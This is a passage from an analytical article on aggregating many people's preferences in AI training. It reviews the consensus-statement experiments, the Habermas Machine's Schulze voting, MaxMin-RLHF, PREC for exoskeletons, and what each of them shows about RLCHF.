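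Bakker and colleagues give the related explanation that selecting by the mean already raised the agreement of the most dissatisfied members, which left the three formulas little room to differ. As a rough calculation, suppose five people's ratings of the candidate statements are normally distributed with the same average, and half of the variation between statements is common to everyone because some statements are better. The correlation between the mean and the minimum rating is then 0.91, so choosing by the minimum instead of the mean would lose only 9% of the gain in mean agreement that selection offers. If one dissenter always gives the lowest rating, the correlation is 0.77 and the loss is 23%.

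The main evaluation, with 530 people, only just detected the full effect of selection on familiar topics. By subtraction, at most 291 people took part in the experiment on welfare functions, so it had little chance of detecting a difference a tenth or a quarter as large as that effect. It can't show that the choice of W has no effect.

The small number of candidates also limited any difference. The best of 16 normally distributed candidates is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. In terms of the KL divergence that limits ordinary RLHF, choosing the best of n responses moves the policy by at most

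ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.8 for n = 16. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty can move it much further, towards responses that the starting model almost never writes. Welfare functions that agree on the best of 16 similar statements could disagree about those.

Scores learned from pairs have an arbitrary zero, which may also have affected the result. Suppose a dissenter would rate two statements 2 and 4, and a satisfied member would rate them 6 and 5. The second statement has both the higher mean and the higher minimum. Now suppose the reward model reproduces these ratings but adds 5 to all the dissenter's scores, which changes no predicted choice. The mean still picks the second statement. But the dissenter's scores are now 7 and 9, so the minimums are the satisfied member's 6 and 5, and selecting by the minimum picks the first statement. Selecting by the mean therefore gives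 a higher actual minimum, as it did in the one reliable comparison. That comparison may still have been due to chance, but nothing in the pairwise training prevents this error.

The Nash product may not have differed from the mean in this experiment. It requires positive scores, but a model trained on pairwise comparisons can return negative ones, and neither the paper nor its appendices explain how the researchers made the scores positive. If they replaced each score r with e^r, the product is e raised to the sum of the scores, so the Nash product and the mean always choose the same statement. If they added a constant, the choice depends on its size, and a large constant brings the Nash product close to the mean. A logistic function would have given more weight to dissatisfied members. The researchers' simplifying assumption that scores are comparable therefore affects two of the three formulas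 they tested.

Researchers could narrow down these explanations without a new experiment, because the successor project's public data include people's own ratings of several statements per question. Applying each welfare function directly to those ratings would show how often the functions choose different statements. If they rarely do, a better reward model would not make the choice of function matter more in such groups. If they often do, the predicted scores are a more likely cause of the null result.

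### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor, the Habermas Machine, which keeps the predictions for each person but replaces the welfare function with a voting rule. The system again writes 16 candidates and scores each one for every member of the group, but then uses only the order of each member's scores. The voting rule, the Schulze method, merges these predicted rankings.

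The Schulze method compares options by majority votes and can resolve cycles. In the earlier example with three options, 65% prefer p to q, 75% prefer q to r, and 60% prefer r to p. p beats q and q beats r, and the weaker of those two majorities is 65%. This is larger than the 60% majority for r over p, so p ranks above r. A similar comparison puts p above q, so p wins.

The researchers wanted a rule under which near-identical candidates don't split the vote, and the Schulze method has this property. This is an advantage over some other voting rules, but not over the mean, because a statement's mean rating doesn't depend on the other candidates.

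*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes how the system runs its elections. Four separate runs of the simulated election produce four statements. The members then rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks the winner. Members write criticisms of the winning statement, the language model uses the criticisms to write new candidates, and the process repeats once.

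In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for preferring votes to welfare functions. Welfare functions rely on the questionable assumption that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared directly. They may also reward participants who greatly exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option.

Both reasons for using rankings are sound, within limits. Rankings discard the arbitrary zero and scale of each person's scores, so the method needs only what a reward model can learn from pairwise training. Participants can still exaggerate in their written opinions, but this can change only the order of the candidates for that person, not how much the person counts. Like the other methods that use only people's preferences between responses, the system can't take into account how strongly people prefer one response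 to another, even when those differences in strength are real.

In the main comparison, 75 groups rated statements by the Habermas Machine and by a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who had received training and could earn a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators weren't professionals, and the comparison doesn't show whether the voting rule did better than a welfare function would have.

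Other tests do show that the personal predictions were important. Tessler, Evans and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and report that the simulated election contributed most to people's agreement with the statements. The reward model this time had only 1.4 billion parameters, yet it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model from 2024, which they prompted but did not train on participants' rankings. This is encouraging for RLCHF, where a small ψ would greatly reduce the computation needed to produce thousands of ratings per response.

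### Minorities and changing opinions in the Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues used embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement with the question, then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the statements. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements.

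The extra weight for minorities therefore came after people had written criticisms. These criticisms may partly replace the information the voting rule discards about how strongly people hold their preferences, because someone who strongly objects to a statement can explain why, and the next version can address the objection. In cohorts with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. A simulated evaluator in RLCHF can lower a response's rating but doesn't suggest how to improve it.

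An average weight of 0.29 is possible even if the minority had no influence in many groups. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues for guarantees on the influence of minorities that hold in every possible deliberation. It also asks whether sampling from the fine-tuned language model is enough to find common ground, and whether four statements from independent runs are enough to choose from. No rule for merging ratings or rankings can help a minority that finds none of the candidate statements acceptable.

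The process also changed people's minds. The researchers measured the gap between support and opposition for a position within each group, before and after the discussions. This gap grew by about eight percentage points, and in one cohort the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. The gap did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with 200 people who were representative of the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

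In RLCHF, a feature vector that includes someone's written opinion describes what that person thought before hearing anyone else. If about 15 minutes of mediated deliberation on a question can move support by 12 points, a developer has to decide whether ψ should predict people's first reactions or their considered views, and better predictions can't settle that choice. Predicting considered views would require training data from people who had deliberated.

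Errors in the personal predictions can also make the simulated election unfair. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the reward model may mispredict the preferences of people who struggle to express their views or who usually write in another language or in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, or asking them for more information when a prediction is uncertain. These remedies need real participants, so they can't correct the ratings of an invented person, such as a rural pensioner.

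### Training with several reward models

Both of these systems choose among a language model's statements without changing the model. MaxMin-RLHF (2024) was an early attempt to use a welfare function in reinforcement learning itself, by training on the average reward of the worst-off group. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 and on Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. They reported that win rates improved over ordinary RLHF by more than 16% on average and by more than 33% for minority groups, and that majority groups did no worse.

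These results came from simulated groups, such as the film-review evaluators described earlier. Ordinary RLHF neither learns the groups' preferences separately nor uses the minimum, so some of the gain may come from the separate learning. Training on the mean of the same group rewards would show how much the minimum contributes.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results on all three familiar welfare measures. It presents preference-based reward clustering (PREC), a method meant for devices such as exoskeletons, which help people walk. In the United States, medical exoskeletons need software validation and clinical evaluation, so validating a separate policy for every user would be impractical. PREC instead learns a few policies and assigns each user to one of them.

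Training has three steps. First, a network learns to predict how the robot's state will change after an action, using recordings from all users but none of their judgements. Second, the method sorts users into K groups by alternately assigning users and refitting reward models, as MaxMin-RLHF does, but it uses "good" and "bad" labels instead of comparisons. A small group could easily overfit, so each reward model also learns from everyone else's labels, with the weight

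ω_ik = 1 if user i belongs to group k, and ν otherwise,

where ν is a number between 0 and 1. Third, reinforcement learning trains one policy for each reward model.

Kim, Lee and colleagues tested this with 30 scripted users on four simulated walking and running robots. Each user weighted three properties of the movement, such as energy efficiency, posture and regularity of gait, with the weights adding up to one. Each user then labelled 50 or 100 short recordings, marking a recording as good if its weighted score was above 0.5.

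A "good" or "bad" label compares one recording with a fixed standard, so it sets a zero point on each user's scale, which pairwise choices do not. Human evaluators could have different standards, but the simulation used 0.5 for every user and all scores ran from 0 to 1, so users were comparable by design.

The researchers measured each user's average score under the policy assigned to that user, then took the mean and geometric mean across all users and the mean across the worst-off 30%. With three or five groups and error-free labels, PREC scored higher than the other methods on all three measures for all four robots. This largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

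A single pooled reward did worse because users wanted different things. Separate reward models for each user also did worse, because 50 or 100 labels were too few to train them. This supports RLCHF's choice to let one model learn from many people, although PREC shares data based on people's labels and RLCHF shares it based on their features.

Reporting several welfare measures was worthwhile, because in one case a developer who looked only at the mean would have missed most of the harm. For the Walker2d robot, removing both the first training step and the extra weight ν lowered the mean from 0.58 to 0.48 and the average of the worst-off 30% from 0.48 to 0.19.

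But PREC doesn't test the choice of a welfare function. Although its stated goal is to maximise social welfare, the reward doesn't include W. Each policy maximises its own group's learned reward, and the three welfare formulas only measure the results. The method also avoids conflicts between groups by giving them different policies, which an RLCHF developer who trains one policy for everyone can't do. And PREC can't assign a new user to a group until that user has labelled something.

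*Deliberative Machines*, a thesis on AI and social choice, covers eliciting preferences and merging them in separate projects. In the first, a language model leads each person through a reflective dialogue about how an AI system should behave and builds a reward model for that person. These reward models were more accurate and needed fewer examples than ones built without such reflection, especially when people's values differed. In the second, a policy represents each person's preferences, and the system writes a consensus statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The merging rule can therefore influence the statement while the system is writing it, instead of choosing among 16 finished ones.

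### Which parts of RLCHF the experiments combine

RLCHF needs a ψ based on features, a sample that represents the whole population, an explicit welfare function and reinforcement learning, and none of these experiments has all four.

| Experiment | Predicts ratings from features | Whose preferences count | How it merges them | Reinforcement learning | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
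| Consensus statements (2022) | yes, from a written opinion | the people in the group | mean, Nash product or minimum | no | people |
| Habermas Machine | yes, from an opinion and criticisms | the people in the group | Schulze method | no | people |
| MaxMin-RLHF | no | simulated groups | minimum | yes | simulated preferences |
| PREC | no | 30 scripted users | pooled labels within each group | yes | a formula |

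Some of the four experiments use human judges and others use reinforcement learning, but none uses both. All four also lack the population sample. The 200 people in the British assembly were representative, but they all wrote opinions and rated the statements themselves. Jury learning comes closer because a developer can specify a jury's composition, but the jurors are evaluators from the training data, and the method classifies comments instead of training a policy.

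Parts that work separately may not work together. When W chooses among 16 statements, an error in ψ can at worst promote one that the language model would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning searches much more widely for responses with high predicted welfare, and can find ones that score well only because of errors in ψ. Simulating people who supplied no data makes such errors harder to detect, because nobody can ask those people what they think.

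Researchers could approach the full method gradually by repeating the 2022 experiment with 16, 256 and 4,096 candidates per question. As the number grows, the predicted welfare of the winning statement must rise on average. If the group's actual agreement stops rising or falls, ψ isn't yet accurate enough for reinforcement learning. Running the test separately for the mean and the minimum would also show whether larger searches reveal differences between welfare functions that didn't appear with 16 candidates.
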